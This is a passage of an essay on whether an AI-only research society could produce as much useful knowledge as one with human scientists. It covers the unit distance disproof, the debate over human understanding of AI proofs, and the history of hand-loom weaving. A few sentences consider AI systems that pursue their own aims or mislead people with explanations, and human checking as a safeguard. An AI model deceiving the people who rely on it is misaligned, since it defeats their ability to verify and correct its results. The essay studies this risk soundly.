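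The model can't be used to judge whether AI could replace human scientists, because it assumes that AI can't work past the frontier of knowledge and so an AI-only society would never expand it. But the model does show that people working with AI may stop trying the distant, unusual ideas they are supposed to contribute. Li and colleagues cite experiments in fiction writing and product design in which AI made individuals more creative but their combined output less varied. A mixed society that wants varied ideas may need some of its scientists to think about a problem before they ask AI about it.

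### A solution that mathematicians missed

Humans can also share a mistake. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine points in a row give eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid gives 12. With a cleverly spaced grid, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant and the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that the exponent would fall towards 1 even for the best arrangement, and for nearly 80 years most experts agreed.

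OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For ever larger values of n, the model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The OpenAI model replaced these with more complicated number systems, which form grids in many dimensions, and flattened them onto the plane. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew that suitable number systems existed, but few of them worked on this problem, and the geometers working on it rarely knew the number theory.

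In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians discuss why people had missed the solution. Thomas Bloom lists four conditions a mathematician would have had to meet: spending a lot of time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, believing that other number systems were worth exploring, and knowing enough number theory to finish. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

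Some mathematicians came close to this idea. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using other number systems and thought of letting them become more and more complicated, as the OpenAI model did, but found the idea too daunting to pursue. Sawin explains that the most natural way to extend Erdős's grid gives no hint that changing the number system helps. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered that the conjecture might be false.

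Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, if someone had brought them together to look for one. But without the AI's result, nobody had a reason to do so. The human researchers were following the same hunch, while the AI had the persistence and range of knowledge to try something else. Posing the problem to the model also took little effort, because OpenAI had given it a whole collection of Erdős's problems, and it solved this one.

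Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have required a major new idea. But he still expected AI to solve many problems that people couldn't easily dismiss as having been easier than they looked. He added that even if AI couldn't yet find proofs that need several surprising ideas, such proofs are very hard for people too.

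### Other results that break with human habits

Some AI systems have departed from human practice even more clearly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI surprising its developers. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played a type of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some in favor of its own, which top players now study.

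The same thing has happened outside games. Dharna and colleagues describe algorithms that proposed physics experiments which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, most of them physicists and computer scientists, argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) that AI can search through families of theories, such as alternative theories of gravity, that human intuition leaves largely unexplored. They still expect people, rather than AI, to recognise that a field needs a new way of thinking. Their examples are Newton, Maxwell and Einstein, who show that people can do this but leave open whether AI can.

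AlphaGo Zero was so original partly because it learned from wins and losses instead of human games. The AI models in the study by Li and colleagues learned largely from overlapping collections of human writing, which may be why their ideas are so similar. Learning by trial and error could make AI more original in other fields too, but only where it can quickly find out whether an attempt has succeeded, as it can in games and mathematics.

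### Can developers make AI more varied?

The simplest approach is to combine different models, but this may not be enough, since the 25 models in that study came from seven developers and still produced one dense cluster of theories. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research finding that forecasts from the most advanced models can be highly correlated, so the best group of models isn't simply the most accurate ones.

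Giving AI agents different information looks more promising. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that agents that each see different evidence copy one another less and revise their forecasts more substantially than agents that all see the same evidence. It also reports that a program can learn from the disagreements in a group of forecasters and do better than every member, and that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the others say. This supports including people, but a weaker AI model with unusual training would do just as well.

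AI can also make up for a lack of variety by running many agents. Suppose each agent has only a 0.1% chance of trying the unpromising-looking approach that would solve a problem, compared with 2% for a person. If 10,000 agents choose independently, at least one will almost certainly try it. In mathematics, a proof checker can then easily identify the successful attempt. In biology, somebody would have to test thousands of bad ideas in the laboratory to find the good one, so it matters much more that the first few ideas are varied. Adding agents won't help if they have all learned to rule the approach out, because the chance of any of them trying it is then zero.

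How long the variety in people's ideas remains useful probably depends on where it comes from. If it comes mainly from chance differences in how people think, developers can imitate it by adding randomness to AI models or varying their training. If it comes from things people have seen that nobody has written down, such as how a disease looks on a hospital ward, it will be harder to replace. Even then, AI researchers could interview nurses about what they have seen, without needing human scientists.

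A good test would be an equal-budget trial like the one proposed earlier, but with AI agents made as varied as possible through different training, evidence and prompts. If the group with people made better predictions, researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the gain shrinks. They should also record which ideas only people proposed and check years later how many proved useful. If people kept supplying a steady share of the useful ideas even as AI became more accurate and varied, that would be strong evidence of a lasting human contribution.

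## Is knowledge useful if no human chose the question or understands the answer?

Even an AI system with accurate and varied ideas has limited compute, so it has to choose which questions to work on. Most truths aren't worth finding out. Nobody needs to know exactly how many grains of sand are on a beach, for example. To produce useful knowledge, an AI system therefore needs some idea of what matters to people.

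### Choosing the questions

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that the significance of a scientific question depends on human interests. Longino (2022) writes in *Science and the Common Good* that Kitcher gave up the idea that one standard of significance fits all of science. For instance, how mosquitoes find people to bite matters much more where there is malaria than elsewhere.

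Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if the public controls its agenda and the uses of its results, but not its methods. He thinks the right agenda is the one people would agree on in an ideal conversation where every point of view was included and everyone took the others seriously. In a review of a later book by Kitcher, Richardson explains that Kitcher rejects both a science that answers only to its own standards and "vulgar democracy", in which untutored citizens decide by majority. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson asks why well-ordered science would necessarily protect the worst-off, as Kitcher believes.

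If citizens should be informed before they decide, someone has to tell them what research could achieve. Human scientists can do this in the mixed society, but citizens in the AI-only society would have to rely on AI, and a system that explains the options can also influence the choice.

One argument for letting people choose research questions is that they may know things about their needs that AI doesn't. Another is that a research agenda may be legitimate only if people chose it, however much AI knows.

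To see how much the information might be worth, suppose that diseases A and B matter equally to people, and that the benefit of research on each grows with the square root of the money spent, so four times the money brings twice the benefit. The best plan is then to split the budget evenly. The table shows what happens if an AI system misjudges how much people care about each disease.

| What the AI believes | Share of the budget for A | Benefit lost |
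|---|---|---|
| A matters 20% more than B | 59% | 0.4% |
| A matters twice as much | 80% | 5% |
| A matters three times as much | 90% | 11% |
| B doesn't matter at all | 100% | 29% |

The AI can be quite wrong about people's priorities without doing much harm, but overlooking a need altogether does a lot of harm. Scientists may not be the people most likely to notice such a need. A nurse or a patient may see it first, and could tell an AI system directly.

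Scientists may be better at turning a need into a question. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that when non-mathematicians pose a mathematical question, it's probably not the one that would help them most, because they can't tell what they need to know without understanding the subject. That is why applied mathematics often requires people with different expertise to work closely together. However, an AI system that knew enough mathematics could take the mathematician's place in that collaboration. People still do part of this work in 2026, but AI may soon do all of it.

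AI could also push research towards questions that suit AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that questions may get priority because machines can handle them easily, rather than because experts judge them significant. Starting with easy questions is sensible if they are worth answering. It becomes a problem if ease replaces importance as the reason for choosing them, which might happen if companies choose problems for publicity.

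In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, the mathematician Terence Tao worries that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, so mathematicians have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. This harm arises only when humans and AI compete for the same problems. With only AI researchers, there would be no human projects to protect, but AI would have to come up with all the new questions itself.

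Computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) that people should choose the research questions even if an AI system knew everything people wanted. They compare setting research priorities to an election. Even if AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They add that people form their values partly by deliberating, so those values aren't fixed facts for an AI to discover.

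This is a good argument for democratic control of science, but it doesn't show that such control produces more useful knowledge. If voters and the AI choose the same agenda, it leads to the same vaccines. The argument also gives most of the choice to people who aren't scientists. Heidari and Mohseni want the public to decide the goals, priorities and uses of research, and researchers to decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. A society where AI did all the research could still vote on its research budget every year.

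The argument also requires more than Kitcher's ideal does. His ideal conversation is hypothetical, so an AI system that correctly predicted its outcome would seem to have found the right agenda without anyone holding the conversation. Keren (2013) rejects the ideal itself in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, arguing that neither Kitcher's reasons nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify measuring science against it.

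Real public deliberation about research priorities might still have practical benefits. People might be more willing to take a vaccine if they had a say in the research behind it, and the discussion could reveal needs that surveys had not covered. But citizens can deliberate whether or not any of them are scientists.

### An argument that assumes AI is better at science

Heidari and Mohseni's larger concern is understanding. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but doesn't explain why its answers are right. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus, a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein. They think people should use the answers, but nobody could say why the vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle were gone.

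They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument doesn't depend on the flaws of current systems. They make no assumption about whether AI will act on human values.

Even then, they say, AI alone can't fulfil one indispensable aim of science, which they call "durable collective human understanding". A community has this understanding if its human members share a grasp of how and why the world works, can explain, predict and contest claims about it, and pass these abilities on to new members. Different members can understand different parts. An archive of correct findings that no human can explain doesn't fulfil this aim.

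They give three reasons for wanting such understanding:

- It is valuable in itself.
- It helps a community to anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems it relies on.
- It makes self-government possible, because people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

Only the reason about failures concerns useful knowledge. Understanding for its own sake and self-government may both be very important, but a society could have more of either without gaining any new cures.

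Even the reason about failures is weak if people have the oracle they describe. If the virus mutates and the vaccine stops working, people can ask for a new vaccine and get a correct answer. Human understanding helps only if the oracle might make mistakes, pursue its own aims or disappear, all of which real AI systems could do. Heidari and Mohseni point out that a system with an excellent record may still be wrong in a new domain, and that people can't confirm its reliability without a check that is at least partly independent of it.

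The effect of human checking would depend on the number of results. Suppose AI produces 10,000 findings a year, of which 100 are wrong. A second AI system checks them all but misses 50 of the errors because it learned the same mistakes in training. If human scientists have time to examine 200 findings and pick them at random, they will come across one of those 50 errors on average. They would do far more good by picking the findings on which the most lives or the most other research depend. Heidari and Mohseni propose a similar priority for explaining AI's results.

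Their test for deciding when scientists may hand a research task to AI has two parts:

- **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The test allows a lot of automation. AI can find and screen papers for a systematic review, because the understanding comes mainly from bringing the papers together. It can also check whether results reproduce. It can't replace an ethnographer without changing the research, since her relationship with the people she studies is the method. Nobody can see whether a scientist formed her own view before asking AI, so Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing understanding in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers,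 where she has to defend the work without AI's help.

They also distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified once someone has checked it by a method the community accepts, such as replication or a proof checker. It is understood once people can also explain, defend and contest it. Society may use a finding that is only verified, but papers should label it as such, and funders should pay people to work out why it holds.

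The AI-only society would fail this test, though it could still have an enormous stock of verified findings that people put to use.

### Lives lost while people catch up

Heidari and Mohseni consider five objections. They made their comparison with elections in response to the one about an AI that knows people's values. The most important objection for useful knowledge is that more people could die under human-led research if AI alone would find cures sooner.

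They reply that nobody has to wait for an explanation before using a treatment that has passed clinical trials. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium to treat bipolar disorder in the same way. Knowing that these treatments work is clearly useful, because doctors could see whether a patient woke up safely or had fewer episodes of mania, and could adjust the dose accordingly.

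Lithium also shows why a missing explanation matters. The effective dose isn't far below the poisonous one, so patients need regular blood tests. A safer drug that worked the same way would be easier to design if someone knew how lithium works. This is another example of Mokyr's narrow epistemic base. But no person or machine has had the full explanation of lithium. In an AI-only society, the AI might have it and could design the safer drug itself. So lithium is a good argument for looking for explanations, but not for needing people to know them.

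The reply deals with delays in using a treatment, but not with how to spend limited money. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a research budget could either help scientists understand an existing treatment or bring a cure six months closer. If the budget goes to understanding, 50,000 more people die, unless the understanding saves lives in some other way. Heidari and Mohseni accept that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones, and say that their three reasons justify this. Two of those reasons have nothing to do with useful knowledge, so the mixed society would produce more useful knowledge only if the third, avoiding failures, saved more lives than were lost to the delay.

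They would also let a society suspend the requirement of understanding in an emergency, provided that the stakes are exceptional, the public or its representatives decide democratically, scientists disclose the suspension, and the results get priority for later explanation. It isn't obvious what counts as an emergency. Cancer and heart disease kill millions every year, and if they count, the test would do little to restrict the most useful medical research.

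### Trusting experts, and trusting machines

Another objection is that people have always relied on experts. Few patients can follow the evidence for their treatment, and a biologist who uses a statistical test usually trusts the people who derived it. The philosopher Ortmann, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, argues that relying on AI requires only that someone has established that it is reliable.

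Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a patient trusts a doctor, some human still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI system's result, the community has a gap in its understanding. But they accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and this largely settles the question of usefulness, because a reliable diagnosis is equally useful whether or not anyone can defend it.

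It is hard to know how far an AI's reliability extends. If trials have tested an AI's drug doses only in adults, its record doesn't show whether they are safe for children. A person who knows how the drug works might foresee a problem. An AI system might too, and people can question it as they can a human expert, although it can't lose its licence or reputation if it is wrong.

One objection to Heidari and Mohseni's principle is that AI systems could be members of the scientific community. If they explain, criticise and correct one another's claims, perhaps their understanding should count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the principle is about human understanding, because science serves human ends. They don't rule out that AI systems could one day become members, but say that this wouldn't make people understand what the AI understands.

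This reply is consistent, but it makes the need for humans partly a matter of definition. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) goes further and calls science "the art of explaining nature to humans". By that definition, an AI-only society that explained nothing to anyone would have no science. This gives a reason to call the AI's activity something else, but the resulting medicines would work just as well.

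Heidari and Mohseni concede that the reason about correcting failures would carry less weight if someone solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably pursued the aims people want it to and people could verify this. The reasons about intrinsic value and self-government would remain as strong as before. By their own account, then, only the argument that human understanding adds useful knowledge depends on AI remaining hard to check.

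The last objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists couldn't work out the theory behind their instruments, and hardly anyone does by hand the calculations that statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists stopped doing such tasks, other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually kept the understanding. AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding. It can also judge the results, which older tools left to people.

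Their example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Other mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because humans had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI proof might have no strategy that any human understands.

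Something is lost when no human understands a result, but the knowledge still exists. An AI proof stays on the server, and people can study it later, as mathematicians are doing with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A craft, by contrast, may be gone for good if the last person who knows it dies without teaching it. The loss would become serious if nobody was left who could study the proofs.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

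On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which appears in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

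Proofs used to be a good proxy for understanding, since hardly anyone could prove a difficult theorem without a new idea that others could learn from. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains why this has changed. It distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and reuse. People almost always had to find an intelligible proof to get a logical one, but AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore regard OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an answer to the problem that may not yet be a solution.

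The medallists also describe how understanding becomes useful. After someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians discuss and simplify the proof until a textbook can present it to students. Decades or centuries later, some of the ideas become tools that everyone uses. The medallists say that if nobody does this work for AI's ideas, those ideas will "never become fully alive".

The case for understanding is stronger in mathematics than in medicine. A drug that works is useful even if nobody knows why, but an engineer designing a pipe gains little from knowing that the speed of an idealised fluid can become infinite. If the Navier–Stokes result turns out to be useful, it will probably be because its methods help with other problems, and someone has to extract those methods first.

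Cohn thinks understanding and usefulness are inseparable. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about how adding whole numbers affects their prime factors. Even if the proof is right, Cohn says, it has had little impact, because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully. But they also don't know that it is right, so nobody can safely build on it. A proof certified by Lean doesn't have this problem, so the abc example can't show how much a certified but unexplained proof would be worth.

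Some prominent mathematicians disagreed with the declaration. Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others want to understand in order to solve problems, and both attitudes are good for the subject. He agrees that people learn from attempting problems. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. Pachter (2026) argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that mathematicians haven't put understanding first either, because they haven't taken good care of students and ideas.

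The Leiden Declaration, which a working group of 16 published in June, lists understanding, clarity and judgment as well as results among the things mathematics produces. The group considers this expertise essential for using mathematics effectively and for asking significant new questions. It recommends that human authors take sole responsibility for the correctness of published work, and that mathematical organisations consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs.

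One of the group's concerns shows why human understanding is needed in practice. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a hospital asks for proof that its new scheduling software never leaves a ward without a doctor, but the formal version counts doctors who are on call at home. The proof could be correct even if the software leaves a ward with no doctor present. AI can help compare the two versions, but somebody at the hospital has to say what they meant. That person must understand the statement, though not necessarily the proof, and could be a ward manager rather than a scientist.

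### Interpreting what people can't discover

Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a world where human scientists only try to understand other people's results. His very short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in Nature, takes the form of an editorial in a future scientific journal. In the story, gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than other people and share their findings through a direct digital link between brains that ordinary humans can't use. No one has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years.

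Some human scientists have given up. The rest practise what the editorial calls hermeneutics, or interpretation. Some decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers. Experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old work on the genes that determine whether a body accepts a transplant. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. A third group watches metahuman laboratories from a distance. Its members argue about strange neutrinos from a particle collider under the Gobi Desert, which they detect with a metahuman device they don't understand either.

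Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were easy to get. The editorial's writer replies that interpretation increases human knowledge just as original research did, and that people may find applications that metahumans overlook. For example, metahumans might not think to look for a therapy that gradually raised an adult's intelligence to their level, though it would matter enormously to ordinary people.

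Interpretation produces useful knowledge if somebody can do something afterwards that they couldn't do before. Reading the transplant papers passes this test if it helps human doctors match donors with patients, but not if metahuman medicine already gives everyone a perfect match. Taking a device apart only to learn what its makers could have explained is closer to smelting bronze. The overlooked therapy is the strongest example because it addresses a need that the better researchers ignored completely, like disease B in the last row of the table.

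The metahumans are an imperfect model for AI, however, because they are people with lives of their own who have stopped paying attention to everyone else. Developers can train AI systems to look for human needs and to explain results in ordinary language. Interpreters are most valuable when the discoverer can't or won't explain its results, so a society could reduce the need for them by building AI that explains its results well.

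Scientists also interpret each other's work, and the physicist who blogs as 4gravitons calls the story's picture of science "oddly familiar" in *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020). Some mathematicians now propose making interpretation a larger part of their job. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to explore, interpret and synthesise what AI finds. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give new "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given new proofs. In a motivated explanation, readers can see why anyone would try each step. They are then more likely to try something similar on another problem, so such explanations can lead to further results. Explaining a proof that nobody uses again mostly satisfies the mathematicians who explain it and their readers.

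### If AI explains, checks and applies its own results

The main counterargument is that AI can do the understanding too. An AI system that is better than people at every research task would presumably also be better at explaining results, finding mistakes in them and using them. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but not at the rest of mathematics (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

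In September, Cohn found AI much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which were often messy and needlessly complicated. That describes the models of the time, and AI has since helped to write a guide to the Riemann hypothesis proof and to shorten its code. Heidari and Mohseni, who argue for human understanding, disclose that the wording of their definition and test came from Claude's suggestions, and that Claude also identified four of the main objections. They can defend the argument themselves, so it passes their test, but AI still did some of the conceptual work that people might have expected to keep for themselves.

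Gowers gives an example of human understanding that turned out to be unnecessary. His group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Large language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, but he still thinks the project is valuable as an intellectual exercise.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" in the other response to the medallists. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge. Satellite navigation now gives anyone their position without any expertise, and nobody regrets it. The comparison works for sailors, but engineers understand satellite navigation very well and know, for example, to correct the satellites' clocks for relativity. Most people who navigate this way therefore rely on the few who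 understand it, an arrangement Heidari and Mohseni accept.

If only AI did science, people could still understand it. A surgeon could ask an AI why a new technique works and get an explanation suited to what she already knows. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

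But the surgeon might not be able to tell whether the explanation was true. In the study of theories about academic writing, judges preferred the AI models' more elaborate theories, which were no better at predicting. A second AI system could give her some protection by using the explanation to predict the outcome of a new experiment. If the prediction failed, she would know that something was wrong without finding the flaw herself. This works less well for explanations of rare events, such as a side effect that appears after twenty years, and it doesn't work if both systems have the same reason to mislead her.

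So human understanding adds most to useful knowledge as insurance against AI failures that other AI systems wouldn't catch, and its value depends on how likely those failures are. Suppose that keeping human scientists reduces the useful knowledge a society gains each year by 2%, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a failure only they could catch. Keeping them then increases useful knowledge on average if catching such a failure would save more than two years' worth. A hidden error in one branch of chemistry probably wouldn't set knowledge back that far, but suddenly losing the AI systems, with nobody able to carry on, could easily set it back further.

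The insurance requires people who can do the checking. Cohn argues that nobody gains a deep understanding by absorbing explanations, however good the teacher, and that people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. If he is right, the surgeon's tutor can't train these checkers by explaining things to them, and at least some of them would have to do their own research, even if AI had already found the answers.

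## Would people go on doing science as a hobby, and what would they contribute?

If AI had already found the answers, funders would have little reason to pay people to look for them again. But people might go on studying stars and beetles for pleasure, just as they still weave cloth, build furniture and play chess even though machines do these things better or more cheaply.

This analogy implies both that people would carry on doing science and that their work would add to useful knowledge. If only the first is true, human science survives, but the mixed society has no more useful knowledge than the AI-only one.

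In *Please, don't automate science!*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2025) describes a panel discussion at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025. He told the speakers that their plans to replace people at every level of science were evil. One of them replied that plenty of people play chess even though computers are much better at it, and that people could likewise do science as a hobby, far from the frontier, perhaps filling in gaps that AI systems leave. Togelius loves games, but he doesn't think playing them is as meaningful as advancing human knowledge.

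A panellist also asked Togelius whether he would really put the joy of research above a cure for cancer. He answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that curing it sooner isn't worth it if they can never do science again. So he accepts that science without people might produce useful knowledge faster. He objects to it because it would take away a main source of meaning in scientists' lives. That is a reason to keep human science even if it adds no useful knowledge. He doesn't object to AI that leaves people important roles in research.

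### From spinning wheels to power looms

An article in The Transmitter uses the automation of cloth-making to predict what will happen to scientists. Machines took over spinning first, which gave hand-loom weavers a "golden age" of cheap yarn and high demand, until power looms replaced them too. The article suggests that pure mathematicians may soon be replaced as the spinners were, while biologists enjoy a boom like the weavers'. Its guesses for how long automating the biologists' work could take are 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

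Economic historians confirm the order of events, but some describe worse outcomes for the spinners. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women, spun by hand around 1770. That was 8% of the British population. The new spinning factories never employed nearly as many. In a survey of 1,563 parishes in the 1830s, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. The Transmitter mentions new careers such as railway work, but these came too late for most of the spinners.

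The weavers prospered for a while. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Someone had to weave the extra yarn, and weaving was easy to learn.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers in the British cotton industry | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
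| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

The weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. It fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while the number of weavers rose by 30%. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, far too few to do most of the weaving, so competition among the weavers probably contributed to the fall in pay. Many stayed because they had few other ways to earn a living. If the weavers are a guide, biologists' pay could fall even while their field is still growing.

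High pay during the boom also helped to end it. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates how fast a power loom had to run to be profitable. A good hand weaver passed the shuttle across the loom 65 times a minute, averaged over working time. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, made only about 35 passes a minute. It could still compete because it ran for longer hours, women worked it for lower wages, and a second machine prepared the yarn. If hand weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, a power loom would have needed to make about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, a speed looms didn't reach until 1822.

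Evidence from Ireland supports Allen's argument. Much the same power looms could weave linen, but Ulster's manufacturers kept using hand weavers until wages rose after the Famine of the 1840s. (Historians disagree about whether high pay also led to the spinning machines. *Spinning the industrial revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) finds that hand spinners weren't highly paid.) A robot could likewise replace biologists while it was still slower than they were, if the boom had made them expensive enough.

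### Who weaves by hand today

Most people who weave by hand today do it for a living. India's 2019–20 census counted 3.52 million handloom workers, according to the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026). The government subsidises their yarn, and a law bars factories from making eleven kinds of textile reserved for hand weavers.

Scotland has a much smaller protected trade in Harris Tweed, which by law must be woven by hand by islanders in the Outer Hebrides in their own homes. The Harris Tweed Authority's *Socio-Economic Impact Assessment of the Harris Tweed Industry* (2026) counts 160 weavers in 2024, who made about 573,000 metres of cloth. Each weaver added about £19,000 of value to the economy, compared with about £42,000 for each job in the mills that spin the yarn and finish the cloth. Nearly three-quarters of the weavers are over 50, which the report calls an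 existential threat to the industry.

Hobbyists are a separate group. Mann's *Guilded Lilies* (2021) describes more than a hundred guilds of weavers, spinners and dyers in the British Isles, with over 5,000 members in total. Some members frown on earning money from the craft. Many hobbyists never join a guild, but even several times that number would be small compared with the 240,000 cotton weavers of 1820, when the population was much smaller.

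Crafts survive mechanisation, but far fewer people practise them as a hobby than did as a trade. The hobby also didn't grow directly out of the trade. In Allen's account, cottage spinners threw their wheels in the barn, and hand looms later became playthings for the middle class. Science could have a similar gap, with professionals leaving and amateurs later having to relearn the skills from books or from AI.

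### Would scientists settle for a hobby?

Scientists who care mainly about contributing something new may give up sooner than hobby weavers. A weaver still gets a scarf even if a factory makes better ones, but a scientist can't be the first to discover something an AI system has already found. In *Making AI Political*, a post from later in December 2025, Togelius writes that most people want to matter and to feel that society depends on them in some way.

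Some evidence from citizen science, in which volunteers help with research, supports this. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites a report that using AI alongside volunteers makes projects more efficient but volunteers more likely to leave. The review also notes that volunteers stay partly because of the social ties they form in their teams. The same seems true of crafts. A founder member of the Shrewsbury guild, who had hardly missed a meeting in 40 years, commented under Mann's article that she valued the friendships most. People who do science for companionship would have less reason to mind that AI was better at it.

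Pleasure alone probably wouldn't keep science going on its present scale. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that scientists also want good careers and the admiration of their colleagues. Without salaries, the sciences people can do cheaply at home would survive best. Mathematics needs only paper, and a small telescope costs less than many people spend on a holiday, but hobbyists can't afford to run a particle accelerator.

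### When AI already has the answer

The analogy with crafts is much weaker for the second claim, that hobby science would add useful knowledge. If hobbyists build 1,000 chairs in a year, there are 1,000 more chairs to sit on, however many the factories have made. But if they make 1,000 scientific findings in a year, and AI would have made 990 of them anyway, they have added ten findings to what society knows, plus any of the others that they reached sooner than AI would have. Finding the same result twice can also help confirm it, but that is useful only if people had reason to doubt it.

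The ten new findings would mostly be the blanks that the panellist mentioned. If AI works through possible research projects starting with those that offer the most value per unit of compute, hobbyists can contribute by taking projects that AI hasn't reached. These would usually be among the less valuable ones, and AI would reach more of them as compute grew. Hobbyists would contribute more where AI had misjudged what people needed, because a valuable question could then be far down its list.

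Hobbyists could still contribute observations. If nobody measures the brightness of an unstable star tonight, no one can go back and measure that night's brightness later. Each measurement is new even if AI has already taken a million others, which is why astronomy still gets so much from its amateurs.

### Amateur astronomers and online volunteers

Symbiotic stars are pairs in which one star draws gas from a giant companion, and their brightness can change suddenly. Amateurs with small telescopes monitor them and put the measurements in public databases. *Symbiotic stars in the era of modern ground- and space-based surveys* (2025) says these data have been indispensable to many professional studies. Amateurs have also discovered new symbiotic stars, including one they found during an outburst.

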